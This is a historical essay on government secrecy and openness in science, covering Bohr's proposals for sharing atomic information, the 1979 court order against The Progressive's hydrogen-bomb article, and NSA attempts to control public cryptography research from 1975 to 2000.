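Bohr was right that the American lead would be short. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Espionage makes this weaker evidence for his claim about physics. According to a Wilson Center account, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, requested technical information and assessed what Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies supplied. But even if the spies saved him two years, the lead without them would have been six years, which is brief compared with the lasting danger that worried Bohr. Bohr was wrong about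 production, which Oppenheimer noted in 1964 had not become as easy as Bohr predicted.

The claim that secrecy causes an arms race is weaker. Stalin had reason to want a bomb once America had one, even if Roosevelt had told him about it. Rivals can also race while knowing a good deal about each other's weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union later did. Secrecy was hardly the main cause, though it probably made matters worse in 1945, since Stalin knew from his spies that his allies were hiding the bomb project from him.

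Soviet spies had already broken the secrecy around the bomb, and theirs was the government that mattered most. Telling Stalin about it privately in 1944 would therefore have given him little new information and done the Allies almost no harm. The main benefit would have been to show him that Roosevelt was willing to tell him. But Stalin could have checked the account against his spies' reports, so a partial one might have done more harm than saying nothing.

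The estimate by Acheson's committee allows a rough calculation. If early disclosure shortens the American lead by one year, and an effective agreement on control is worth twenty such years, then disclosure is worthwhile when it raises the chance of agreement by more than five percentage points. Someone who valued agreement as highly as Bohr did would need only a small chance of success to favour disclosure. Oppenheimer doubted that even that chance existed, since he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope".

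Bohr also relied on the promise of peaceful atomic energy to make cooperation attractive. Oppenheimer thought this was a weak incentive in 1945, because useful power was at least several years away and much of Europe was hungry and homeless.

The claim that control requires openness has held up best. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants reached it by studying what inspectors would have to know. But it depends on a feature peculiar to atomic weapons, which Bohr recognised in March 1945. Making the explosive material takes such distinctive efforts that a supervisor with a right of access should be able to detect them. In 1950 Bohr warned that medical science had also created means of killing on a terrifying scale. In that case there was no scarce material to guard, and he could only call for universal confidence and responsibility.

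### A state that takes and gives nothing back

Stimson raised the most serious objection in a paper he gave to Truman at Potsdam on 21 July 1945. What he saw of Soviet rule had shaken him, and he doubted that any system of control could work with a country whose citizens had no freedom. Until that changed, he wrote, "we must go slowly in any disclosures". A closed government could study what an open one published, promise to do the same, and conceal whatever it liked. But by that September, at his last cabinet meeting, Stimson was arguing for an open and friendly approach to Russia.

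Bohr replied that he was proposing an exchange, so a government that refused to open up would not receive everything the others had to offer. He also thought the offer was worth making even if Stalin refused it. It would show people everywhere that the side making it was ready to be open, and Stalin's refusal would amount to admitting that the Soviet government lacked confidence in its own cause.

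The first reply covers open refusal but not cheating, which is why the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted warning signals and disclosure by stages. The second depends on people hearing about the offer, which a closed government can prevent. According to *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985), the letter did not appear in Russian until October 1985, thirty-five years after Bohr wrote it.

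The letter had little effect in the West either. The Korean War broke out sixteen days after the letter's date. The letter also coincided with the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to abolish nuclear weapons. Bohr refused to join the petition because he thought any approach had to begin with a full exchange of information. He went back to approaching statesmen in private, without much success.

Later governments tried parts of what Bohr wanted. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military bases and photograph each other's territory from the air. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected it as spying. The United States photographed Soviet territory anyway, using aircraft and satellites, and by 1961 the photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans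 feared. They corrected this exaggerated fear, as Bohr would have expected, but both sides kept building more missiles. An Open Skies treaty followed only in 1992, after the Cold War ended. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

The Soviet opening of the late 1980s is better evidence for Bohr. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), held for the letter's seventy-fifth anniversary, the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control adviser, Evgeny Velikhov, with helping to open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. American scientists were recording tremors near the main Soviet test site in 1986, more than a year before the two governments signed a missile treaty that allowed inspections on each other's territory. Openness came before the treaty, as Bohr had recommended. But it depended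 on a Soviet leader who already wanted to change his country's policy, whereas Bohr had hoped that an American offer would produce that change.

### Openness about the bomb and openness about how to make it

In 1944 Bohr asked Roosevelt to tell Stalin that the bomb was coming and to discuss what it would mean. He did not propose giving Stalin a design. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later alleged that Bohr had also passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The Cold War International History Project (1994) then published the report that Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, had sent to Stalin in 1945 about the Soviet approach to Bohr. Bohr's recorded answers mostly repeat what the American government had already released in the Smyth Report.

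The distinction is harder to maintain under a system of control. Bohr wrote in 1945 that safety would require universal access to full information about scientific discoveries, and inspectors do need technical knowledge to recognise a hidden plant. But they can do much of their work without knowing how to build a bomb. The Acheson–Lilienthal scheme left that information until last, and later inspectors counted missiles without learning how to design a warhead.

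Oppenheimer distinguished more clearly between what the public should know and what should be kept from it in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953). By then he had given up hope of an early agreement with the Soviet Union, and he asked for candour mainly towards Americans and their allies. He thought the public should know roughly how many atomic weapons the country had, what they could do, how fast this was changing and where the enemy stood. He wanted other secrets, some of them important, to stay secret. Secrecy rules bound him too, so he had to describe the arms race without the figures he wanted published.

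Oppenheimer argued mainly that secrecy was producing bad decisions. A former president had publicly doubted the evidence of Soviet atomic bombs. So had a distinguished scientist and the officer who had run the wartime project (evidently Groves), neither of whom still had access to the evidence. An officer in the air defence command had said that it was not really American policy to try to protect the country, because that would interfere with retaliation. Oppenheimer thought such follies occurred because even people who knew the facts could find nobody to discuss them with.

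Oppenheimer said that the enemy already knew the size of the arsenal, since an intelligence service could piece it together from published material, though private citizens would not take the trouble. He also thought it would be very dangerous if the enemy did not know, because a government that underestimates its rival's weapons may start a war that it would otherwise avoid. Neither point applies to a weapon design that the enemy lacks, so he could argue for publishing the number of weapons while keeping their designs secret.

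## The 1979 court order against an article on the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer wanted the public to know how many atomic weapons the country had, but he wanted the designs kept secret. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, decided to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, because its editors thought secrecy about the design kept citizens out of the debate. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked the article's publication for six months. This was the first test of the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy provisions against a publisher.

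### The presumption against stopping publication

The judge's order was a *prior restraint*, which blocks publication in advance rather than punishing the publisher afterwards. American courts distrust such orders, partly because a judge has to predict the harm, and partly because the public can't assess a ruling about words it has never seen. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a scandal-mongering Minneapolis newspaper. The Court allowed a few exceptions; for instance, a government at war could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships.

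The Court applied this presumption in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government lost six to three. The justices in the majority gave different reasons, and the lawyers in 1979 argued mainly over Justice Potter Stewart's. He would have allowed a restraint only if disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Dangerous scientific information will rarely meet that test, because the harm usually depends on what an unknown reader does years later.

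### How the article reached the court

Howard Morland, who wrote the article, was a former air force officer who had an economics degree and had taken a few undergraduate science courses. In *The Holocaust Bomb*, Morland (1999) recalls that he first wanted a diagram of the bomb for an anti-nuclear slide show, with a corporate logo on each part. Then he learned from a book by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, that the central idea was still secret. He compared encyclopedia articles on the subject, two of them by members of the original design team, and noticed inconsistencies between the articles.

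Morland also toured weapons plants, interviewed officials and tried out his guesses on physicists. Two of those physicists and two colleagues from Argonne National Laboratory later described the case in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), which says Morland's research took six months. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, says two years, perhaps because he counts the time before the magazine commissioned the article.

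Sam Day, the managing editor, sent the draft to several reviewers. One of them, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rathjens telephoned the magazine to urge the editors not to print it. When they refused, he sent it to the Department of Energy and told the editors he had.

Day submitted the article himself on 27 February and asked the department to verify its technical accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data, and on 2 March they offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

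The government sued on 8 March. The local judge disqualified himself, so the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order the next day. According to Morland, Warren had not yet read the article. Warren said he would want to think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda.

Warren held a full hearing on 26 March and issued his written opinion that day. The law reports date the case to 28 March, presumably because he signed formal findings of fact then. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) offered the two sides mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer, who would try to agree on what to cut. He gave the two sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. The offer failed, and he issued a preliminary injunction to last until a trial.

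### Facts that become secret when someone puts them together

The magazine mainly argued that Morland had used only public information. The government replied with the *compilation argument*, that he had created a secret by putting public facts together. It also relied on the doctrine that atomic information is secret from birth. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, called this a unique theory for an injunction against the press.

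Together, the two claims left a writer with almost no safe way to work. Under them, anything Morland thought of himself was secret as soon as he thought of it, and anything he found in a library could become secret when he wrote it up beside his other findings.

Warren found that some concepts in the article were not public, as the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn in an affidavit. He added that even where the facts were public, Morland had needed skill to recognise the relevant ones and guess correctly. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

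This is a reasonable point, since a good compilation saves its readers work. The witnesses disagreed sharply about how much work Morland's article would save. In *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's selection from the affidavits, a government witness says that getting from the public literature to the article would take extensive analysis and creativity, while a defence witness says it would take only hours.

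The Argonne physicists were somewhere in between. Some of Morland's ideas were new to them, but none of the physicists had tried to work out how a hydrogen bomb worked, and they thought any competent physicist who did try would probably reach the same ideas. Warren did not say how much work a compilation must save before it becomes a secret, so the argument could cover any good review article on a sensitive subject.

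### What a medium-sized country would gain

Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He thought it "could possibly" help a medium-sized nation move faster by steering it away from approaches that don't work. Only five countries had the weapon twenty-six years after the first American test. He reasoned that delay could matter even if other countries would eventually build one, and pointed out that Hitler's V-1 and V-2 had come too late to change the outcome of the war.

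He also gave an example of experts missing something simple for a long time. In the late 1930s, he wrote, French physicists left an elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction, and nobody noticed for about a year.

Publishing an idea speeds up a weapons programme only if the programme would otherwise have had to wait for that idea. Suppose a country needs six years to build its plants and make the material, and its physicists would need two years to find the principle. If the two efforts run in parallel, publication saves no time. It would save time in a country that already had everything else, but Warren did not ask how many such countries there were.

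Warren's wording also became firmer without any new evidence. He wrote in his opinion of 26 March that the article "could possibly" help such a nation. Two days later, he signed findings that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage" to the United States. The evidence he discussed supports only the first statement, which does not meet Stewart's test.

### The disparity of risk

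In his most influential argument, Warren compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but someone could correct that error later, whereas wrongly allowing it could irreversibly "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

By the usual reasoning for decisions under uncertainty, a judge should stop an article if the probability that publication leads to catastrophe, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do, is greater than the benefit of publishing. But if the harm is so large that nothing can outweigh it, any probability above zero is enough, and the judge no longer needs to know whether the danger is likely.

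That rule would forbid a great deal. About 4.4 billion people were alive in 1979, so one extra chance in a billion of killing everyone meant an expected loss of four or five lives. Nobody could rule out so small a risk from a nuclear physics textbook, or from an editorial that might persuade an enemy that the country would not fight back. The rule would easily have justified suppressing the Smyth Report. Newton's advice to Boyle about his mercury was too broad in the same way.

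The rule also fails by its own standard, because secrecy carries some risk of catastrophe too. Oppenheimer had argued in 1953 that secrecy was producing foolish defence policy, and that an enemy who underestimated America's weapons might start a war. If *q* is the probability that suppression leads to catastrophe, the judge has to compare *p* × *H* with *q* × *H* + *B*. *H* is on both sides, so its size alone cannot settle the comparison. When *H* is enormous, the result depends on whether *p* is larger than *q*, but Warren considered only *p*.

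His argument, like the defence of automatic secrecy, works better as a case for a short delay. The *New York Times* initially supported such a delay, saying on 11 March that a monthly could tolerate a week or two of restraint. A short delay is useful if somebody uses it to find out how large the danger is. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) proposed an independent panel of experts to do this, with the support of three of the Argonne physicists. Warren declined, saying that a panel would merely add to the conflicting opinions. By the end of March the *Times* had turned against the government.

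### Bethe and Kidder

Bethe and Ray Kidder conducted the best technical argument of the case in private letters. Bethe, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, was the government witness who most impressed Warren. He had also been censored himself, when the Atomic Energy Commission cut his *Scientific American* article in 1950. Kidder designed nuclear weapons at Livermore and testified for *The Progressive*. He suspected that Bethe had signed his affidavit without seeing all the evidence, so he wrote to him in April 1979. Morland (2002) published the ten letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* after Kidder had the secret ones declassified.

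Kidder argued that the central principle had not been secret since 1976, when a Soviet physicist described it to an open audience in connection with fusion power research. Japanese scientists had cited that work, and German scientists had discussed the principle with Kidder. In 1977 Livermore's classification officer had warned Washington that foreign groups knew of the principle and that it would probably be public within a few years.

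Bethe went through the documents one by one and found that none gave the secret away. A foreigner might get the idea by putting two of them together, but he would have to be very astute, and the most creative scientists do not usually read much.

Kidder replied that a government that wanted a hydrogen bomb would appoint a competent group to search the literature systematically and compare the documents. He put the probability that such a group would miss the secret at zero. He added that if the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, Bethe could not also assume that other countries would look for it like amateurs. Bethe agreed that this was the source of their disagreement and that some governments would probably set up such a group.

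Bethe's best evidence was that France, which he wrote had capable physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, needed ten years after its first atomic bomb to test one. He was less worried about West Germany and Japan, which had decided against nuclear weapons, than about South Africa and Argentina, and to a lesser extent India and Brazil. He thought their scientists might not be quite good enough to find the idea themselves, and that Morland was serving it to them "on a platter". An easier way to get the hydrogen bomb might even tempt a government that had so far decided against nuclear weapons.

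The French example is weaker than Bethe made it sound. He dated the first French bomb to 1958, but France tested it in February 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb eight and a half years later, in August 1968. One of the government's affidavits put the gap for the five countries at between two and nine years, so France was the slowest, while China took less than three. Kidder thought politics and technology might explain the delay as well as ignorance. Wellerstein gives him some support, reporting that French officials came to feel they must test a hydrogen bomb soon after China had done so in 1967. Still, Kidder never ruled out a missing idea as the reason.

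Kidder also thought that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. He wrote that if people understood that scarce bomb material was the only real barrier, they would put more effort into controlling that material. Bethe accepted that building a hydrogen bomb took much more than the idea, but he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep secrecy as the first line of defense for as long as possible. That principle is sound when secrecy does little harm, but in this case secrecy required the first injunction of its kind against an American magazine.

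Bethe ended the exchange with a handwritten note in which he still disagreed about the French but agreed that Kidder was right about two of the documents. Kidder reads this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but Bethe may have been accepting only the narrow correction that Kidder's previous letter had made about each document.

Later events fit Kidder's view better. South Africa gave up its atomic bombs, and Argentina and Brazil never built any. India said that it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea said so in 2017, but neither date suggests that the 1979 article sped up their work. The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions would suffer, but in 1984 he wrote that the article had helped by removing the glory from weapons design. He thought it was probably no coincidence that the number of countries with nuclear weapons had stopped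 growing, though Pakistan later acquired them.

### Suing over a secret confirms it

Before the lawsuit, nobody outside the weapons programme could tell whether Morland was right. The Argonne physicists had found serious errors in his draft and could say only that the general layout seemed reasonable. Government witnesses then said in public affidavits that the article correctly described the essentials of American hydrogen bombs. Kidder remarked that officials had told the world with much fanfare that a man with an undergraduate degree in economics had discovered the secret.

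Even without the affidavits, the lawsuit would have been evidence that the article was correct. Suppose a foreign physicist gives the article a one in five chance of being right, and thinks the department would sue over nine in ten correct articles but only one in ten incorrect ones. After hearing about the lawsuit, he should raise his estimate from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent. A sworn statement that the article is correct removes most of the remaining doubt.

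Norris Bradbury had advised saying almost nothing about the Pennsylvania physicists' book for this reason. The government's lawyers in 1979 had to say more, because they had to prove that publication would do harm, and a wrong description would do very little. Even if they had filed every technical statement under seal, the lawsuit itself would still have been a strong hint that the article was accurate.

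In a recording by the Minnesota public radio network (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that the court order barred him from saying whether a Milwaukee newspaper's article on the bomb was accurate.

Bethe conceded that the publicity gave other countries a reason to look into hydrogen bombs even if the article never appeared. But he asked what else the government should have done, since it could protect nothing if fear of drawing attention to major secrets always kept it from acting. Kidder answered that the government should act only where it could show that the information was both important and secret. If it was unlikely to prove secrecy, it would do better to let the article appear without comment. This is good advice for officials who know what is already public, but these officials did not. The government had declassified a 1956 weapons report by mistake, and an ACLU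 researcher found it on open library shelves.

The Argonne physicists wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain about the affidavits and explain what officials had confirmed. The department classified the letter, and the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it in June.

### Hansen's letter and the withdrawal

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ran a contest for hydrogen bomb designs based on public information. He submitted the designs to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one that officials classified would win.

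In August, without having seen Morland's article, he described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy and sent copies to several newspapers. The department classified the letter, and on 15 September it obtained an order forbidding the *Daily Californian* to print it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* printed the whole letter. Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* gives the paper's circulation as 11,398. Like Szilard with Joliot, the government needed every publisher to hold back, but its court orders bound only a few.

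On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it was dropping both cases. Its spokesman said that Hansen had exposed the three "critical concepts" the government was trying to protect, according to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). By saying so, the spokesman also confirmed Hansen's guesses.

The government probably withdrew for two reasons. An injunction was of little use by then, which may have been reason enough. Three appeal judges had also heard the magazine's case on 13 September, and Knoll, in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, thought that the government was looking for a way out before they could rule against it. By his account, officials had already admitted that two of the three concepts were public and said that Morland had got the third wrong.

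The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and the article appeared in the November issue. Wellerstein writes that reporters were bored when Morland presented the secret to them. Warren had seen no plausible reason why the public needed such details to debate nuclear policy, and the Argonne physicists had also told the editors that Morland could make his case with far fewer. Day answered that the details were the point, because he wanted to dispel the mystique that kept the public out of the subject. It is hard to prove that an amateur can find a secret unless one does, but he can prove it to a judge without publishing the secret.

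### What the case left undecided

The government dropped the case but did not give up the doctrine behind it. No appeals court has ruled on whether Congress could make privately developed atomic information secret from the moment it is created, or on whether the compilation argument is legally valid. The government had also claimed on appeal that the First Amendment does not protect technical information, and the judges never ruled on that claim. The magazine's lawyers asked them to decide the case anyway, warning that officials could avoid review indefinitely by dropping a case whenever someone else published the secret.

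The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. Other judges may cite the opinion but don't have to follow it, and it concerned only a temporary order that a higher court later lifted.

Other publishers could also see the consequences of resisting. Knoll put the magazine's legal bills by then at $150,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government gives up efforts to suppress*. Three days after the withdrawal, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials suspected sympathetic scientists at Argonne and Livermore of helping the writers. The Justice Department considered criminal charges for another year before announcing in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

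## Government control of cryptography research, 1975–2000

The government had no statute for cryptography like the one it relied on when it sued *The Progressive*, which covered privately developed ideas about atomic weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, had not needed one while hardly anyone outside government did serious work on codes. When more outsiders began doing such work in the mid-1970s, the agency turned to export rules, patent law and research grants to control what universities published. It also sought a new law, and when that failed, it asked researchers to let it read their papers before publication.

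### A short idea

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key first, usually sent by courier. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which explained how two strangers could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent.

For example, Alice and Bob publicly choose a prime number, *p* = 23, and a base, *g* = 5. In every calculation they keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

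1. Alice secretly picks 6. She works out 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625, which leaves 8, and sends Bob the 8.
2. Bob secretly picks 7. He works out 5<sup>7</sup> = 78,125, which leaves 17, and sends Alice the 17.
3. Alice raises 17 to the power 6 and gets a remainder of 12.
4. Bob raises 8 to the power 7 and also gets 12.

Alice and Bob now share the number 12, which neither of them sent. The method works because (*g*<sup>a</sup>)<sup>b</sup> equals (*g*<sup>b</sup>)<sup>a</sup>. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 8 and 17 still has to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Here she can try all 22 possibilities. If the prime has many hundreds of digits, Alice and Bob's computers still finish almost at once, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover the secret powers in a useful time.

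In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised a related system called RSA. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key will decrypt it. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product. After *Scientific American* described RSA that August, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed several people on both sides of the dispute.

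He also quotes an internal NSA history saying that the agency "regarded the technique as classified" even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material. In Bostrom's terms, the technique was an idea hazard. Cutting a few details from the paper would not have made it safe, because a competent programmer needs little more than the four steps above to implement the technique.

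In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations set out the agency's two main fears. Foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and adopt better ones, and outsiders might publish principles that the American government's codes relied on. The second fear was serious because code machines stay in use a long time. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a study for the National Academy of Sciences, Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) noted that some equipment dated from soon after the Second World War and that the agency was designing systems to last until 2030.

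### Export rules and Meyer's letter

American law treated encryption devices as munitions. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 required a licence to export them or technical data about them. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its authors might be breaking these rules by publishing on cryptography. The institute was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University that included work by Hellman and his students. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

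Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In a memo to Schwartz, he acknowledged that secrecy about codes had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed good codes too and that lacking them was itself a security threat. He had already tried to avoid "stepping on [the] toes" of the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which topics to leave alone. Researchers outside the atomic programme had faced the same problem.

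Schwartz concluded that publication was legal. He added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him. Schwartz thought a professor could survive a long court case better than students could, so on 10 October Hellman presented the papers of two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action.

A Senate committee found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. In *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, a secret NSA history that the agency has since partly declassified, Thomas Johnson (1998) agrees that Meyer "took matters into his own hands". But Johnson adds that Meyer had been promoting the idea inside the agency, which was already considering using export rules to stop publication. The academics therefore had reason to suspect the agency's intentions, even though they were wrong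 about who had sent the letter.

In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser, Frank Press, that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas. Neither Press nor the department made the opinion public. By September 1980 the NSA's lawyers had read it and disagreed, but the House Committee complained that academics negotiating with the agency over publication had still not received it. Researchers therefore continued to worry that the rules could be used against them.

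### Secrecy orders

Patent law gave the agency a firmer power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of a defence agency thought that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office had to order the inventor to keep it secret. An inventor who disobeyed could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. An official told the House Committee that in fiscal year 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Two hundred of those orders covered work that was already marked as classified when the application arrived.

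George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977 and received a secrecy order six months later. The order gave no reason, set no time limit and offered no way to appeal. After protests and press reports, officials rescinded it in June 1978. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since the previous summer, blamed middle managers for requesting an order on material already in print. He set up a board of senior staff to check future requests.

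That board considered a cheap voice scrambler designed by Carl Nicolai and colleagues in Seattle. A reader's comment under Schneier (2021), a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a declassified NSA article about the case. The agency's research staff and the staff who protected American communications both opposed an order. One official said it was too late to "close the door" because the technique was already so public. The operations staff wanted the order anyway, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". Officials lifted this order too, in October 1978.

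Like Judge Warren the following year, Inman treated secrecy as the cautious choice when experts disagreed. But Nicolai wanted to sell a device that would protect people's conversations, so suppressing it also left some conversations less secure. Inman later gave this drawback much more weight.

Secrecy orders also affected only inventors who applied for patents. Inman told *Science* that if Davida had published in a journal instead, there would have been no question of stopping him. This gave researchers a reason to publish before officials saw their work. The government had long protected the secrecy of its own best inventions by not applying for patents. By 1980 the NSA had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than forty years old.

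### Grants

The National Security Agency (NSA) could also try to influence research before publication. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all work on cryptography. Fred Weingarten, an NSF programme director, had asked the foundation's lawyers about a similar claim two years earlier, and they had found no law to support it. According to his notes, the visitors later said they would have to get such a law passed.

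Weingarten agreed to send the National Security Agency (NSA) relevant grant proposals but refused to accept secret reviews of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Three weeks later, one of the NSA visitors thanked the National Science Foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, told his managers that he had made no such agreement.

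Reviewing proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous results. The NSA had earlier approved a grant to Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the wording of his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest had not yet invented RSA when he wrote the proposal, so he could hardly have warned the agency about it.

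In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman it would not fund parts of his research. Inman telephoned the next day to offer NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency might classify his results. The story reached the front page of the *New York Times*. In December the foundation approved his grant on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. When the foundation considered a new grant for Rivest, MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version. MIT's cryptographers already sent their papers to the NSA, but no earlier than they sent them to other experts for comment.

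Inman also obtained a promise that the Office of Naval Research would coordinate its grants with the NSA. Control through funding was less visible than a secrecy order. A funding agency need not explain why it has turned down a proposal, so outsiders cannot count the projects that officials stopped this way.

### A law that Congress did not want

Inman asked senior staff what to do about public cryptography, and they gave him three options: do nothing, seek a law, or try persuasion. G Group, the division that worked on the codes of many smaller countries, argued for doing nothing. Its staff said that any public discussion would make those countries think about their codes and buy better machines. They were worried about an attention hazard, which Meyer's letter had already created.

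Inman first sought legislation. Daniel Silver, the agency's chief lawyer, drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive cryptologic information for up to five years, with prison for anyone who disobeyed. Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act, but his bill was more modest in one respect, because its restrictions would have expired unless Congress or the board found a way to renew them.

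Johnson called the draft "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and President Carter's staff wanted to protect academic freedom. The House Committee later reported "no shred of evidence" that private ideas about codes were born classified. Hellman thought a law would not have worked, since researchers would give a hundred talks before submitting a paper.

In January 1979 Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He still thought the government had too little power over private cryptography, but he accepted that any restriction should cover only a small core of critical information. He said the government should have to justify each restriction to a court and compensate anyone who lost money because of it. These terms would have met several objections to the Atomic Energy Act, but they would not have helped researchers know in advance which information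 belonged to the core.

### Voluntary review and Davida's dissent

Inman had meanwhile gone to Berkeley, where he and the faculty talked for an hour without understanding each other. Then Michael Heyman, the university's vice chancellor, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth. The discussion led to the Public Cryptography Study Group, which the American Council on Education set up with NSF money. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

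None of the academics received a security clearance, so they had to accept the danger without seeing the evidence for it. In May 1980 they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, leaving open whether they would recommend it. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Under the plan they eventually proposed, authors would send papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency could ask for changes or delay, with as much explanation as it felt able to give. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the result.

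Hellman voted for the plan, and only Davida opposed it. In his minority report, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems. He had told Congress that a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working machine almost overnight. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the agency would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

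By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. According to Wallerstein, it thought two of them affected national security and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The system did not become compulsory, so Davida was too pessimistic on that point. The agency once even helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it.

The agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. Forty-six papers were too few to show whether this fear was reasonable. Even if as many as one paper in sixteen had been a blockbuster, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of finding none among 46. Simultaneous submission also meant that a journal's referees would probably have copies of such a paper by the time the agency recognised it. A researcher who had made a real breakthrough would also have the strongest reason to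 refuse a request to keep it secret.

The scheme was also unusually easy to run. Wallerstein counted only a few dozen researchers in the field, most of them working together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency understood the subject as well as the authors did. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the arrangement eventually "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. However, the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Perhaps the offer of review formally remained open, but fewer and fewer authors used it.

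### How long the secrets lasted

British government cryptographers had discovered public-key cryptography first. A Columbia University page on its history credits James Ellis of the intelligence agency GCHQ with proving in 1970 that it was possible. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a variant of RSA, and a few months later Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. O'Reilly's *P.S* dates Williamson's first internal report to 1974. GCHQ did not publicly acknowledge the work until 1997.

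| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by outsiders | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| A system of the RSA type | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years |

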